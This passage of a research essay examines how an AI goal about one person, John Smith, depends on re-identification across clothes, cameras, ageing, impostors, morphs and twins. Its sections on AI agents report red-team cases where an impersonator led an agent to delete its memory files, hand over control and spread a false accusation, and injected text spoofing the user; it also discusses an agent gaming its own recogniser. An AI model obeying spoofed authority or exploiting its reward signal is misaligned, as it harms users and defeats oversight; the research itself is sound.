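The two systems also learned from different data. Nir and colleagues trained a new network for each benchmark, so the MINER network tested on LTCC had already learned from LTCC's cameras. Its lead on LTCC is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do with cameras it was not trained on. Kim and colleagues trained one network for everything. Its 4.9 million training images include the training images of both benchmarks, but about 90% are web photographs of celebrities, which the researchers sorted by face. Unsurprisingly, the network is good with faces.

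Results for an older method, CAL, show how much those cameras matter. CAL scores 18.8 mAP on LTCC when it trains on LTCC and 3.1 when it trains on PRCC, although both training sets contain changes of clothes. Learning to ignore clothes in one place evidently does not teach a method to ignore them everywhere.

### A new place and new clothes together

In *Identity World Model*, Ye, Narayan and Patel (2026) argue that a network that learns to ignore changes does so only for combinations it saw in training. Their system, IDWorld, instead takes an image or video of a person and predicts the features a recogniser would extract if that person were wearing plain grey, seen from the side or from behind, reduced to a silhouette, or shown in a close-up of the head. It then compares two people under the same imagined conditions, giving more weight to the conditions that suit the pair. Despite its name,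 IDWorld models only a person's appearance, not the surrounding world.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on CCPG, a set of walking videos of 200 people. In one test people carried different bags, and in another they changed their whole outfit. The researchers trained one version on CCPG and another on a separate dataset, CCGR-MINI. BiggerGait was the strongest earlier method on CCPG.

| System and training data | Different bag, Rank-1 | Different outfit, Rank-1 |
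|---|---|---|
| IDWorld, trained on CCPG | 97.9 | 92.3 |
| IDWorld, trained elsewhere | 95.8 | 39.4 |
| BiggerGait, trained on CCPG | 97.5 | 89.8 |
| BiggerGait, trained elsewhere | 86.7 | 23.2 |

A new outfit alone lowers IDWorld's score by 5.6 points, and a new place alone lowers it by 2.1. When both change, it scores 39.4%, far below the roughly 90% it would score if the two losses simply added up. The true figure for an entirely new place may be even lower, because IDWorld used some labelled data from CCPG to decide how to weight the imagined conditions.

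This is probably the most important result here for a goal about John. Designers might test their system on him in a new city in his old coat, and then in his home city in a new coat. The system could pass both tests and still fail to recognize him in the new city in a new coat.

The combination does less damage on some other datasets. The same version of IDWorld, trained on CCGR-MINI, scores 79.2% on a dataset in which people put on a coat, and 80.5% and 86.9% on two others with changes of clothing, the second of which is the video dataset CCVID. CCPG may be harder because its changes of clothing are more varied. The spread between 39.4% and 86.9% is still a problem for designers, because they would not know beforehand which of these datasets John's future would resemble.

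A network's training before re-ID also affects how well it recognises people in new places and different clothes. In *Not All Starting Points Are Equal*, Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025) gave 18 widely used image models the same further training on a pool of clothes-changing images. On PRCC, which was not in the pool, the models' Rank-1 ranged from about 30% to about 60%. Two models with the same architecture but different earlier training differed by 19 points. Neither a model's accuracy at classifying objects nor its re-ID accuracy before the further training predicted its re-ID accuracy afterwards well. A designer would therefore have to test whether a model still recognises John in another suit, because the model's general quality is not a reliable guide.

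### Years and ageing

Re-ID researchers call a test "long-term" if people's clothes and surroundings change, which can happen within a day. PRCC, LTCC and CCPG do not test whether a system can match a man of forty to a photograph of him at twenty. Celebrity photographs may span some years, but clothes, pose and camera also change between them, which makes any effect of ageing hard to separate.

Kim and colleagues tested SapiensID on five sets of face images, two of which, AgeDB and CALFW, contain pairs of photographs taken at different ages. It judged at least 94.8% of the pairs in each set correctly. This suggests that faces keep a good deal of identifying information as people age, so ageing may be a smaller obstacle than a change of clothes when the system can see the face clearly.

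However, these are verification tests, which check whether two images show the same person. An error rate of a few per cent per pair would produce many false matches in a search through a city. The tests also use cropped, aligned faces, which a ceiling camera in a station rarely provides.

A goal meant to last for decades needs recognition to keep working when age, clothes, cameras and surroundings all change together. No result described here tests that. The CCPG figures suggest that measuring each change separately would give a poor estimate, because two changes that each caused a small loss alone caused a very large one together.

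### What continual relearning would and would not repair

Hibbard expects agents to keep learning, which should help with gradual changes. If a city replaces its cameras one by one, a system that keeps training can learn how familiar people look through the new ones. If it sees John every week, his hair will be only slightly greyer than in the last image, but after a gap of twenty years the difference would be large.

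Relearning can also destroy what the system knew. In *SCORE*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) study networks that learn from one dataset after another and cannot return to the old ones. When people in a dataset keep the same clothes, the network learns to use clothing to recognise them. When people in the next dataset change clothes, it learns to stop relying on clothing. Training on a third dataset without changes makes clothing useful again and overwrites what the network learned from the second. Training an AI on a week of footage in which nobody changes clothes could therefore make it worse at recognising John in different clothes the week after.

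One remedy is to store several clusters of embeddings for each person instead of one. John in his work clothes and John in his running clothes can then form separate clusters under the same name, so the network does not have to either rely on clothes or ignore them. When new data arrives, training keeps the new clusters consistent with the old ones, and the final network is the average of the old and new versions. This addresses the forgetting of earlier data, but it requires labels that show who is in each new image.

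An agent following John around a city would have no one to label the people in its images. It could use its own matches as labels, as Iqbal and colleagues do when they adapt their network to unlabelled images. But if the network mistakes Peter for John and trains on that match, it moves their embeddings closer together and becomes more likely to repeat the error. A login or other contact through a channel could provide better labels, because it does not depend on what John is wearing.

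Relearning the model does not update the specification either. If the designers supplied a photograph of John at forty, it still shows him at forty when he is seventy. The agent could replace it each year with a recent picture, but if it once chose a picture of Peter by mistake, that picture would become the standard for all later matches. The risk of this mistake grows with each replacement, as it does with each gap in tracking. It would be safer to keep every photograph, with its date and the evidence that it shows John, because the agent could then find a wrong one later and remove it along with the matches that depended on it.

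## What impersonation of a target shows

New cameras and new clothes cause accidental recognition errors. An AI that pays for John Smith's medical treatment gives other people a reason to cause errors deliberately, because anyone it mistakes for John gets the treatment. If the treatment is worth £50,000 and an attempt to pass as John costs £200, the attempt is financially worthwhile when its chance of success is above 0.4%.

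The rate of accidental errors is a poor guide to how often the AI will help the wrong person. A system might mistake only one stranger in 10,000 for John, but that rate describes strangers who aren't trying to pass as him. An impostor can change his appearance and try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, he has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Other people can then copy the method that worked.

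Researchers distinguish impersonation, in which someone tries to be recognized as a chosen person, from evasion, in which he only tries not to be recognized as himself. Evasion is usually easier because any wrong answer will do. The most dramatic results in this field are for evasion, so they are weaker evidence about the risk that a stranger passes as John.

### Matching a chosen person on camera

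In *advPattern*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) carried out the first physical attack on a re-ID network. Volunteers wore printed, computer-generated patterns attached to their clothes. The researchers had white-box access, meaning they knew the network's structure and all its parameters. They also had pictures of the wearers from each camera's viewpoint, but could not alter the images in the system.

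In the physical impersonation test, five people wore patterns at 14 positions, roughly five to ten metres from the cameras. The network ranked the chosen target first for 47.1% of queries on average, with rates ranging from 0% to 80% across positions. All 14 rates are multiples of 20%, as they would be if each wearer either succeeded or failed at each position. The average would then represent 33 successes out of 70, a small sample.

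*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, Cranfield University, 2026) covers only digital attacks, in which software pastes a patch onto an image. Its main advance is convenience, since one trained program can produce a patch for any chosen target. The program learns from the recogniser it will attack, so this method also requires inside access. The paper includes tests on a network the program had not learned from, but gives those results only for evasion.

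| Study | Setting | Recogniser and target | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Digital | Two re-ID networks, target from the researchers' own campus dataset | Target ranks first | 74.4% and 78.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Digital | The same networks, target from Market-1501 | Target ranks first | 55.8% and 68.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Physical | One of these networks, targets from both datasets | Target ranks first | 47.1% |
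| Claudel and colleagues | Digital | ResNet50, celebrity faces | Similarity to target passes a threshold | 54% |
| Claudel and colleagues | Digital | FaceNet, a face recogniser, celebrity faces | Similarity to target passes a threshold | 27% |

On FaceNet, the patch raised the average similarity to the target from 18% to 48%, but the similarity to the person in the picture was still 69%. A system that checks whether a picture shows John might therefore accept an impostor, while a system that searches for the best match would more often identify the impostor correctly. ResNet50 gave different people a similarity of about 66% even without a patch, which probably helps explain why it was easier to fool.

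Success rates also depend heavily on the test. Claudel and colleagues cite a rate of up to 75% for an earlier attack that used printed spectacle frames, but list the same attack at 9.1% in their own comparison. These results show that a recogniser can work well on ordinary images and still make many errors that a deliberate search will find. They are not good estimates of how often an impostor would fool a system in ordinary use.

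The networks from 2019 were weak by current standards, with Rank-1 scores below 80% on Market-1501. Better ordinary accuracy does not seem to have solved the problem. *CityGuard* (2026) tests TransReID, a stronger network, which scores 95.2% Rank-1 on Market-1501 normally and 3.7% under a digital attack.

### How far defences help

The main defence is adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly alters images to mislead the network, and the network learns to match the altered images to the right people anyway. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines this with synthetic pictures of people who appear rarely in the training data, and with exercises that make the network generalise to people it has not seen.

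They tested the defence on Market-1501 against digital attacks with white-box access:

| Network | Rank-1, ordinary images | Rank-1, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.0 | 0.2 |
| Best earlier defence | 88.4 | 24.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 88.2 | 55.2 |

This is a large improvement for a fairly small loss of accuracy on ordinary images, although the attack still makes the network fail on almost half of the queries. A slightly stronger version of the attack reduces the score to 45.9%. When the researchers trained the defended network on Market-1501 and tested it on DukeMTMC-reID, it scored 34.7% on ordinary images and 12.9% under attack. A defence that works in John's home town may therefore protect him much less in a new city.

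The attack in these tests pushes an image towards the person whose images are least like it. This resembles impersonation, but the attacker doesn't choose the person, and the score measures only whether the right person still ranks first. Making an image match a chosen person, such as John, is harder, so the defence might work better against that kind of attack, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure this.

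### Documents that match two people

An impostor can also tamper with the description that the system compares him with. For example, a face morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces. If an official puts one in a passport, both people may be able to use the passport. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, say that nobody knows how common morphs are but cite several detected cases, including some in Slovenia and one in which activists got a photomontage into a passport. Ordinary border and immigration checks uncovered the known cases.

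Morphs are a particular problem for Hibbard's view because the specification itself is wrong. If John's file contained a morph of him and another man, both men would match it, and a better recogniser might still accept both. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an official US test programme, sets each recogniser's threshold so that only one ordinary stranger in 10,000 matches, then counts the morphs that match both of the people in them. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, a May 2026 report on the programme, leading developers' recognisers have become much better at matching genuine photographs over seven years, but they have become little, if at all, less vulnerable to morphs.

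This is evidence against assuming that impersonation errors disappear as recognition improves, though a face recogniser has far less information than a capable agent would. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes more favourable early research by Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna, which suggests that recognition systems are getting better at resisting morphs, although the attacks are also improving.

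Software that detects morphs has made clearer progress. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that detectors working from a single photograph generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures. By August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-photograph detectors caught up to 100% of morphs made by software they had trained on, with the same rate of false alarms. For unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. Detectors that also had a second, genuine photograph were more consistent, and the best caught between 72% and 90%.

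Even a good detector produces many false alarms when morphs are rare. Suppose 100 of a million passport applications contain a morph. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would flag 72 morphs and about 10,000 genuine photographs. Many passport offices also scan printed photographs, and *Printed and Scanned* (2026) reports that this can make morphs harder to detect without making them less effective against recognisers.

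Ngan and Grother think it is more effective to keep morphs out of the system, for instance by having a trusted attendant present for the photograph. This supports identifying people by history, because the photograph is reliable only if somebody knows who sat in front of the camera.

### Impostors and AI agents

Impostors can also exploit names and accounts. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own e-mail accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord, and invited 20 researchers to probe them for two weeks. One researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner, and asked the agent to take privileged actions. The agent refused because Discord also gives each account a permanent ID, and the researcher's ID had not changed.

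The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of its earlier suspicion, and it judged who was speaking mainly from the name and tone. It accepted the impostor as its owner, deleted the files that stored its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative control.

Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before this attempt succeeded. After the two weeks ended, a team member used the same method again. Posing as Chris, she told the agent that a named man was dangerous, and the agent sent the false accusation to its e-mail contacts. The agent would have looked fairly safe on average across all the attempts, but once the researchers found one weakness, they could exploit it repeatedly.

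The researchers suggest including the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. This would have stopped the attack on Discord, but they expect the approach to be harder when an agent works across several services that don't share an ID. The ID would also identify Chris's account rather than Chris, so it would not help if somebody stole the account.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of impersonation in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They placed text imitating a message from the user inside material, such as an e-mail, that an agent read while doing a task. In a simple set of office and household tasks, agents carried out the false user's request more than 95% of the time with every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time.

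A second test included requests that a model might refuse even from its real user. The researchers therefore compared how often each model obeyed the same request from the real user and from an impersonator. Claude Opus 5 obeyed the real user 28.6% of the time and the impersonator 29.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, which distinguished them best, the figures were 34.8% and 22.0%. The researchers did not use the filters that some tools apply to incoming text, so agents in ordinary use may be safer.

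The cause resembles the problem of clothes in re-ID. The software that runs a model marks where each message came from, but a user's messages also have a typical style and layout. In ordinary conversations the marks, style and layout all indicate the same source, so training gives the model little reason to rely on the marks. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading style, and it remained vulnerable to most attacks that imitated layout. Training it against false layout did not protect it against misleading style.

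The researchers had more success with a detector that reads a model's internal activity to estimate which source the model attributes each piece of text to. The detector raises an alarm if this estimate differs from the true source, and it separated genuine text from imitations almost perfectly. It can make this comparison because the software always records which channel the text came through. A system watching John through street cameras has no such record to check against.

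Some agents have resisted impersonation. *Agents of Chaos* also records an agent that rejected more than 14 variations of a fake claim to authority. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), researchers planted messages falsely attributed to the user in ten tasks, and no model acted on them. Requests attributed to somebody else worked more often. The agents in that study had a set of rules to follow, and a bare claim to be the user is probably easier to reject than a close imitation of the user's messages. The success of requests attributed to other people also shows that an agent can do what an outsider wants without mistaking him for its user, which better recognition would not prevent.

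### When the agent exploits its own recogniser

An agent whose utility depends on a recogniser could exploit the same errors as an outside impostor. The attacks on re-ID networks are relevant because a search program, not a person, produced the patterns. The program searched for images that raised a similarity score, and it found some that scored highly without showing the target. An agent would be running a similar search if it looked for plans that scored highly on its recogniser.

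The agent might have better access to the recogniser than any outsider. An impostor has to wear something that still works when he turns or walks away from the camera. An agent that controls its own cameras could alter the images directly or choose which ones the recogniser receives. Tests that alter digital images probably overstate what an outsider can achieve in the street, but they may be a better guide to what such an agent could do. Defences that rely on keeping the recogniser's parameters secret would help little if the agent could read them.

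This applies less to an agent that computes utility from its world model, as Hibbard proposes, because altering the pictures would not raise its score. It could still exploit errors in its binding procedure, but image experiments give only indirect evidence of how common such errors are.

An impostor wants John's treatment for himself, whereas the agent wants a high score and may not care who gets the treatment. If the agent's goal refers to John, an impostor interferes with it, so the agent has a reason to expose him. But if the goal refers to whoever the recogniser accepts, the agent may have a reason to help a healthy impostor, much as it could gain by giving John's password to someone healthier.

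None of these studies tested an agent that attacked its own recogniser to raise its score, so they don't show whether an agent trained to look after John would search for errors to exploit.

### Whether several sources of identity are enough

Designers could require an impostor to pass several checks, such as a face, a fingerprint and a password. If each check accepts 10% of impostors and the checks are independent, only 0.1% pass all three. This would make many attacks unprofitable. Suppose the extra checks raise the cost of an attempt to £5,000 and reduce its chance of success to 5%. An attempt to get the £50,000 treatment would then return £2,500 on average, which is less than it costs. If the AI controlled benefits worth £1 million, the same attempt would return £50,000 on average. The checks therefore have to become stronger as the benefits the AI controls become more valuable.

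The calculation also assumes that one trick cannot defeat several checks, and this is often false. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes an attack that gets past a face matcher, a morph detector and a detector of fake faces at the same time, with a success rate of up to 32.75%. If the three checks were independent, each would have to let through about 69% of attacks to produce that result. They are not independent, because all three examine the same face. (Some of the tests also used a lenient setting, at which the matcher accepts 5% of ordinary strangers.)

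The agent that mistook a researcher for Chris relied on a name and a tone of voice, and the researcher controlled both. The models that Edelman and colleagues tested relied on style and layout, which the attacker could imitate in the same text. Ngan and Grother suggest a passport office could combine four checks, but all four examine the submitted photograph. They also recommend fingerprints or iris scans where a country stores them in the passport. These are more independent, because officials often collect them in person and an applicant has less opportunity to alter them.

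Requiring more checks also makes the system more likely to reject the real John. If each of three checks wrongly rejects him 2% of the time and he has to pass all of them, the system rejects him about 6% of the time. If he had to pass only one of the three, the system would almost never reject him, but an impostor could then choose the weakest check.

Independent sources are a good defence against outsiders, who would have to corrupt each one separately. They may protect much less against an agent that exploits its own recogniser, because it could have access to the cameras, the password system and the medical records at once. To limit such an agent, designers would need sources it cannot alter, such as enrolment records that another organisation keeps. People who know John could also help, if they can meet him without relying on the agent to tell them who he is.

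## Descriptions and appearances that fit more than one individual

Many people fit a description of John Smith without trying to impersonate him. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match several structures in the agent's model, and Strawson's example of a duplicate region of the universe shows that no general description can, in principle, rule out multiple matches. In practice, most short descriptions of a person also fit thousands of others.

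### How much information it takes to single out one person

One bit of information halves the number of candidates. Since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, it takes about 33 bits to pick one person out of the 8 billion alive. An attribute that is true of a quarter of people supplies two bits. Suppose John's specification lists eight such attributes and they are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the chance of having another. One person in 4^8, or 65,536, has all eight, so about 122,000 people fit the specification.

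Real attributes are rarely independent. A man with grey hair is more likely than average to be retired and to wear reading glasses, so these facts add less information once the agent knows his hair is grey. Suppose the first attribute is true of a quarter of people, and each later one is true of half of those who still fit. The eight attributes then supply 2 + 7 = 9 bits instead of 16, and about 15.6 million people remain. Unusual combinations, such as having grey hair and being under thirty, exclude more people than independent attributes would, but John may not have one. Correlation is a particular problem with relatives. John's brother Peter has the same surname and ancestry, and probably a similar height and build, so attributes that exclude nearly every stranger may not exclude him.

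Even 33 bits is not quite enough, because a description that fits a random person with a probability of 1 in 8 billion will on average fit about one person besides John. Being 99% sure that a description fits nobody else takes about 40 bits, or 20 independent attributes of the kind above. But long descriptions contain mistakes. If each of the 20 attributes has a 5% chance of being wrong or out of date, there is only about a 36% chance that John himself fits all of them.

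Written records distinguish people much better than appearance does. An 80-year span contains about 29,000 possible dates of birth, so a date of birth supplies nearly 15 bits. If 10,000 other people have John's full name, on average only about 0.3 of them will also have his date of birth, and an address will usually exclude anyone left. But a date of birth isn't visible on camera, so even when the records single out John, the agent still has to connect them to a particular man. Knowing where he is helps a great deal, because picking one person out of a town of 20,000 takes only about 14 bits.

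### Searching for a person from a written description

Text-based person retrieval is re-ID with a description as the query, such as "a man in a green anorak carrying a striped umbrella". It works like ordinary re-ID, except that a second network turns the text into an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching texts and images closer together. Because the system ranks images by similarity, a wrong detail in the description lowers John's rank but does not exclude him, whereas a strict checklist would rule him out.

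The main benchmark, CUHK-PEDES, dates from 2017. *Chat-Driven Text Generation and Interaction for Person Retrieval* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects results in which the best Rank-1 on this benchmark rose from about 55% for a 2019 method to 76% for one from 2024. *CONQUER* (Xie, 2026) reports 77.1% on CUHK-PEDES, 67.7% on ICFG-PEDES and 68.4% on RSTPReid. When its network trained on one of these benchmarks and searched another, Rank-1 was between 41.0% and 58.6%. Searching by description therefore becomes less accurate in a new setting, much as searching by photograph does.

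Both systems try to improve a vague description without consulting anybody. They find a gallery image that seems to fit, have a language model answer questions about it, and add the answers to the query. In *CONQUER*, this step raised Rank-1 on RSTPReid from 66.2% to 68.4%. The step would be risky for a goal about John, because if the chosen image shows Peter, the added details describe Peter and the new query fits him better than the old one did. *CONQUER* reduces this risk by using only images that the language model accepts with high confidence, but a close lookalike could still pass. Getting the extra details from somebody who knows John would be safer.

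### Questioning a witness

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-ReID*, built a system that does ask. Their dataset contains 54,749 images of 13,051 people. For each image, the language model GPT-4o wrote a brief description, which stands for what a witness says first, and a detailed one, which stands for what the witness could remember if prompted. A search then works as follows:

1. The system ranks the gallery using the brief description.
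2. A selection program chooses four of the leading candidates.
3. A questioner model looks at these four images and asks about something that might distinguish the right person.
4. A second language model plays the witness and answers from the detailed description, without seeing any images.
5. The system adds the answer to the description and ranks the gallery again.

The best question depends on which candidates remain. If nearly all of them wear dark trousers, asking about trousers is unlikely to help, but asking about bags might eliminate most of them. During training, the researchers tried every available question at each step and taught the questioner to prefer the one whose answer most improved the right person's rank.

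The witness in this system never learns whom the search has found. *Interactive Person Retrieval with On-the-Fly Visual Feedback* (Qian, Zhang and Wang, 2026) presents VFI-ReID, a system that shows the simulated witness a leading candidate in each round. The witness describes one way in which the person it remembers differs from the candidate, and then the questioner asks its question. A real witness might forget to mention a rucksack until shown a man without one.

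| System | Rank-1 at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-ReID | 35.9 | – | – | 64.0 | 73.2 |
| VFI-ReID | 62.1 | 76.4 | 80.1 | – | – |

The rows are not directly comparable, because VFI-ReID uses a different search network that already does much better with the brief description. Without feedback on candidates, VFI-ReID reaches 75.2% after two rounds, so the feedback adds about five percentage points.

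These large improvements suggest that many of the initial errors came from vague descriptions rather than poor matching. Getting more answers seems to matter more than choosing the best question. When Lu and colleagues trained their questioner on randomly chosen questions instead of the most useful ones, it still reached 72.3% after five rounds.

The tests are easier than a real search in several ways. Both test galleries contain 1,508 people, so singling one out takes about 11 bits of information, compared with about 20 in a city of a million. The witness is a language model working from a description that another model generated from the target's picture, so the tests leave out the forgetting, mix-ups and lies possible with a human witness. The target is also always in the gallery, as in other closed-set tests.

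VFI-ReID also asks the witness for a difference even when the leading candidate is the right person, which is the case at the start of 62% of searches. A human witness could end the search by saying "that's him."

### Whether an agent notices that it should ask

The re-ID systems ask questions because their designers built them to, but an agent looking for John would first have to notice that its description fits more than one man. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents notice this kind of problem when they search the web. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 research tasks containing 463 deliberate ambiguities. To create one, the researchers typically took a question with a single answer and replaced a distinguishing detail with one that several candidates share. In 176 cases, the description fits several entities. The rest involve factual errors,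 different versions of something, or unclear criteria.

At each step, an agent can search, answer, or ask a simulated user. If it asks about the ambiguity, the user gives it a clue that separates the candidates. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks, and 71.4% when the researchers removed the ambiguities. Warning the agents that a question might be ambiguous raised the average completion rate across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test and may do better.

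Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did when they reached an ambiguity. Agents that searched and then asked a question got past it 93.4% of the time on average, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed straight away and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. The researchers think that agents in the last group had often found several candidates but failed to ask which one was right.

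The 93.4% figure probably overstates the benefit of asking. The agents chose when to ask, so they may have searched longest on the hardest points. The simulated user also always had a helpful clue, whereas a real user may not know that there are two John Smiths, let alone how to tell them apart.

Ambiguities between entities were among the harder ones for the agents to notice. Choosing one of two suitable entities tends not to conflict with what the agent finds, as a factual error would. If an agent looks for "John Smith, a plumber in Leeds" and finds one, everything it reads about him may be consistent, so nothing will prompt it to look for a second. The agents had less trouble phrasing questions. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but scored 94.7% for their accuracy.

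### Cars of the same model and colour

In the cases so far, someone could supply a detail missing from the description. Manufactured objects are harder to tell apart because factories make them alike on purpose. Mots'oehli and Babeli (2026), in *Front-to-Back*, point out that general image networks such as SigLIP2 may not distinguish two white saloon cars, since these networks learn to group similar things rather than separate individual ones.

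They tested this with cameras on the front and back of a car driving on South African roads. In each of 500 cases, a vehicle appears ahead, drops out of sight, and later appears behind. The task is to pick it out from at least three candidates.

| Who or what does the matching | Picture of the first vehicle | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 17.8% |
| Colour comparison only | Cropped | 47.6% |
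| SigLIP2 | Cropped | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | Cropped | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | Full scene | 62.8% |
| People | Cropped | 92.2% |
| People | Full scene | 94.0% |

The difference between GPT-5.5 and SigLIP2 is not statistically significant. People do much better than either model with the same pictures, so most of the models' errors come from failing to use the available detail, not from real ambiguity. The models also do worse with the full scene, possibly in part because the vehicle is smaller in those pictures.

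Two cars of the same model and colour will seldom appear among a few candidates, but they are common in a whole city. The dataset in *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026) distinguishes 13 colours and 136 models, which makes 1,768 combinations. If a city's million cars were divided evenly among these, each combination would describe about 566 cars. A popular model in white would describe many more. A sharper picture would help tell these cars apart only if it showed a distinguishing mark, such as a dent or a sticker.

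A number plate distinguishes most cars that look alike. Three letters and four digits allow about 176 million different plates. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes vehicle exteriors as generic and the plate as a unique identifier. But *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) points out that plates can be fake, missing, or illegible in darkness or heavy rain, and that a driver can change a plate far more easily than a car's make or model. Plate and appearance are more useful together, because a stolen plate can be detected when it is on the wrong model. A thief can avoid this by putting the plate on a car of the same model and colour. Times and locations may still reveal the deception, since a plate that appears in two distant cities within ten minutes must be on two cars.

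Time and place can also help when nobody can read the plate. According to Mots'oehli and Babeli, the vehicle benchmarks VeRi-776 and CityFlow include such information to narrow the search. (Their own prompt told the models not to use a vehicle's plausible position on the road as evidence of identity.)

Suppose John's car is one of 566 that look the same, and a camera records it heading towards a second camera, which it should reach within a three-minute window. If each of the other cars passes the second camera once every ten days, at random times, an average of about 0.12 of them will pass in that window. If exactly one car of this kind appears in the window, and John had a 90% chance of taking that road, the probability that the car is his is about 99%. If he had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to about 49%. The image is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely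 from what the agent knows about John's habits.

Other mass-produced goods raise the same problem more clearly. Two new phones may look identical, so only a serial number or a record of where each one has been can show which is John's. After a year of use, scratches may distinguish them, but only for somebody who knows which phone had which scratches. Confusing two new phones usually does no harm because either will do, but a goal about John's health can't be met by improving someone else's.

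### Identical twins

Identical twins are the closest human equivalent. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they account for 3 or 4 in every 1,000 births, so John probably isn't one. But Hibbard's list of all living humans would include roughly 50 million people who have, or once had, an identical twin.

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested face recognisers on twins for NIST. They set each recogniser's threshold so that only one in 10,000 comparisons between strangers of the same sex produced a match. At that setting, five leading recognisers matched one identical twin to the other in at least 99.5% of comparisons. For fraternal twins of the same sex, the rate was between 78% and 85%.

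The result for fraternal twins matters more for John, because fraternal twins are genetically no closer than ordinary brothers. It suggests that Peter might also pass as John, although their age difference would help to separate them. A threshold high enough to exclude twins would reject too many genuine matches to be practical. Hanaoka and colleagues also found that recognisers that were more accurate on ordinary photographs were no better at telling same-sex twins apart.

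Zang and colleagues collected photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins. They chose each threshold using other twins instead of strangers, which gave the recognisers a better chance of telling twins apart. The best recogniser judged 76.5% of image pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and about 97% for the same recogniser on standard tests. Its embeddings therefore contain some information that separates twins, but that information is not used when the threshold is set for strangers.

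The photographs contain more information than the recognisers use. In 43 of the 80 pairs, a mole or another skin mark distinguishes the twins. For three of these pairs, Zang and colleagues erased the mark from one twin's photographs and found that the embeddings hardly changed. They suggest two reasons:

- Twins probably make up far less than 1% of the people in the training data, so the network has little reason to learn such details.
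- Developers routinely mirror training images, so a mole on the left cheek is sometimes on the right, and the network learns to ignore its position.

Retraining a recogniser without mirrored images gave 78.6%, which is not a significant improvement. Some marks are also hard to see because the images are only 112 pixels on each side.

People can do better with good pictures and enough time. Zang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 25 people judged whether pairs of high-quality portraits showed one person or two twins, and were right 93% of the time on average. The participants mentioned moles, scars or freckles for over 40% of their correct answers and only 15% of their wrong ones. Software designed around such marks reached 88.4% accuracy in *Facial mark based biometric differentiation of identical twins* (2026), though the tests used different photographs, so the scores are only roughly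 comparable. *AHAN* (2026) concludes that no method yet solves the problem in all conditions. Still, much of the apparent ambiguity between twins arises because recognisers discard details that could distinguish them, and higher resolution and different training could probably remove some of it.

Other parts of the body distinguish twins more reliably. Their fingerprints are quite different because conditions in the womb shape the fine ridges, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Can biometrics tell identical twins apart*. Even their DNA differs slightly, and Zang and colleagues say that very thorough sequencing can find the differences. The University of Notre Dame's *Twins are intriguing subjects for Notre Dame biometrics researchers* adds that each twin has unique irises.

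Software can treat two people's marks as similar even when each mark is unique, and some methods do this more than others. In its iris recognition test, NIST (2026) cites research by John Daugman, who found that the traditional matching method gives twins only slightly higher similarity scores than strangers. The gap is much larger for at least some newer methods that use deep learning.

### What an answer can settle

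Suppose John has an identical twin, James, and the agent's description fits both. The agent asks its designers which twin they mean, and they reply "John, the one born first". This settles whom the goal concerns, but the agent still does not know which of the two men in the kitchen is John, and the designers may not know either. The agent needs a distinguishing mark, such as a fingerprint, or a record of where each man has been. Even a unique mark depends on some history, because the fingerprint is useful only if somebody took it from John earlier and knew that he was not James.

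Asking a question helps an agent tell candidates apart when the person answering knows a fact that differs between them and the agent can check that fact for each one. If a town has two John Smiths and the designers mean the baker, an agent that knows people's jobs can identify him from the answer "the baker". The answer "the one with the kind face" would probably not be enough. The re-ID experiments largely satisfy both conditions by design, because the witness's memory comes from a picture of the target and consists mostly of visible details.

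Some ambiguities can be resolved only by asking what was meant. A goal about "John Smith's doctor" could refer to the woman who treats him now or to whoever treats him in future. If he changes doctors, no fingerprint or tracking record can show which one the designers meant, because the agent may already know everything about both. DiscoBench's ambiguities about versions and criteria are similar. An agent that treats these ambiguities as gaps in its evidence may keep searching when it should ask which meaning was intended.

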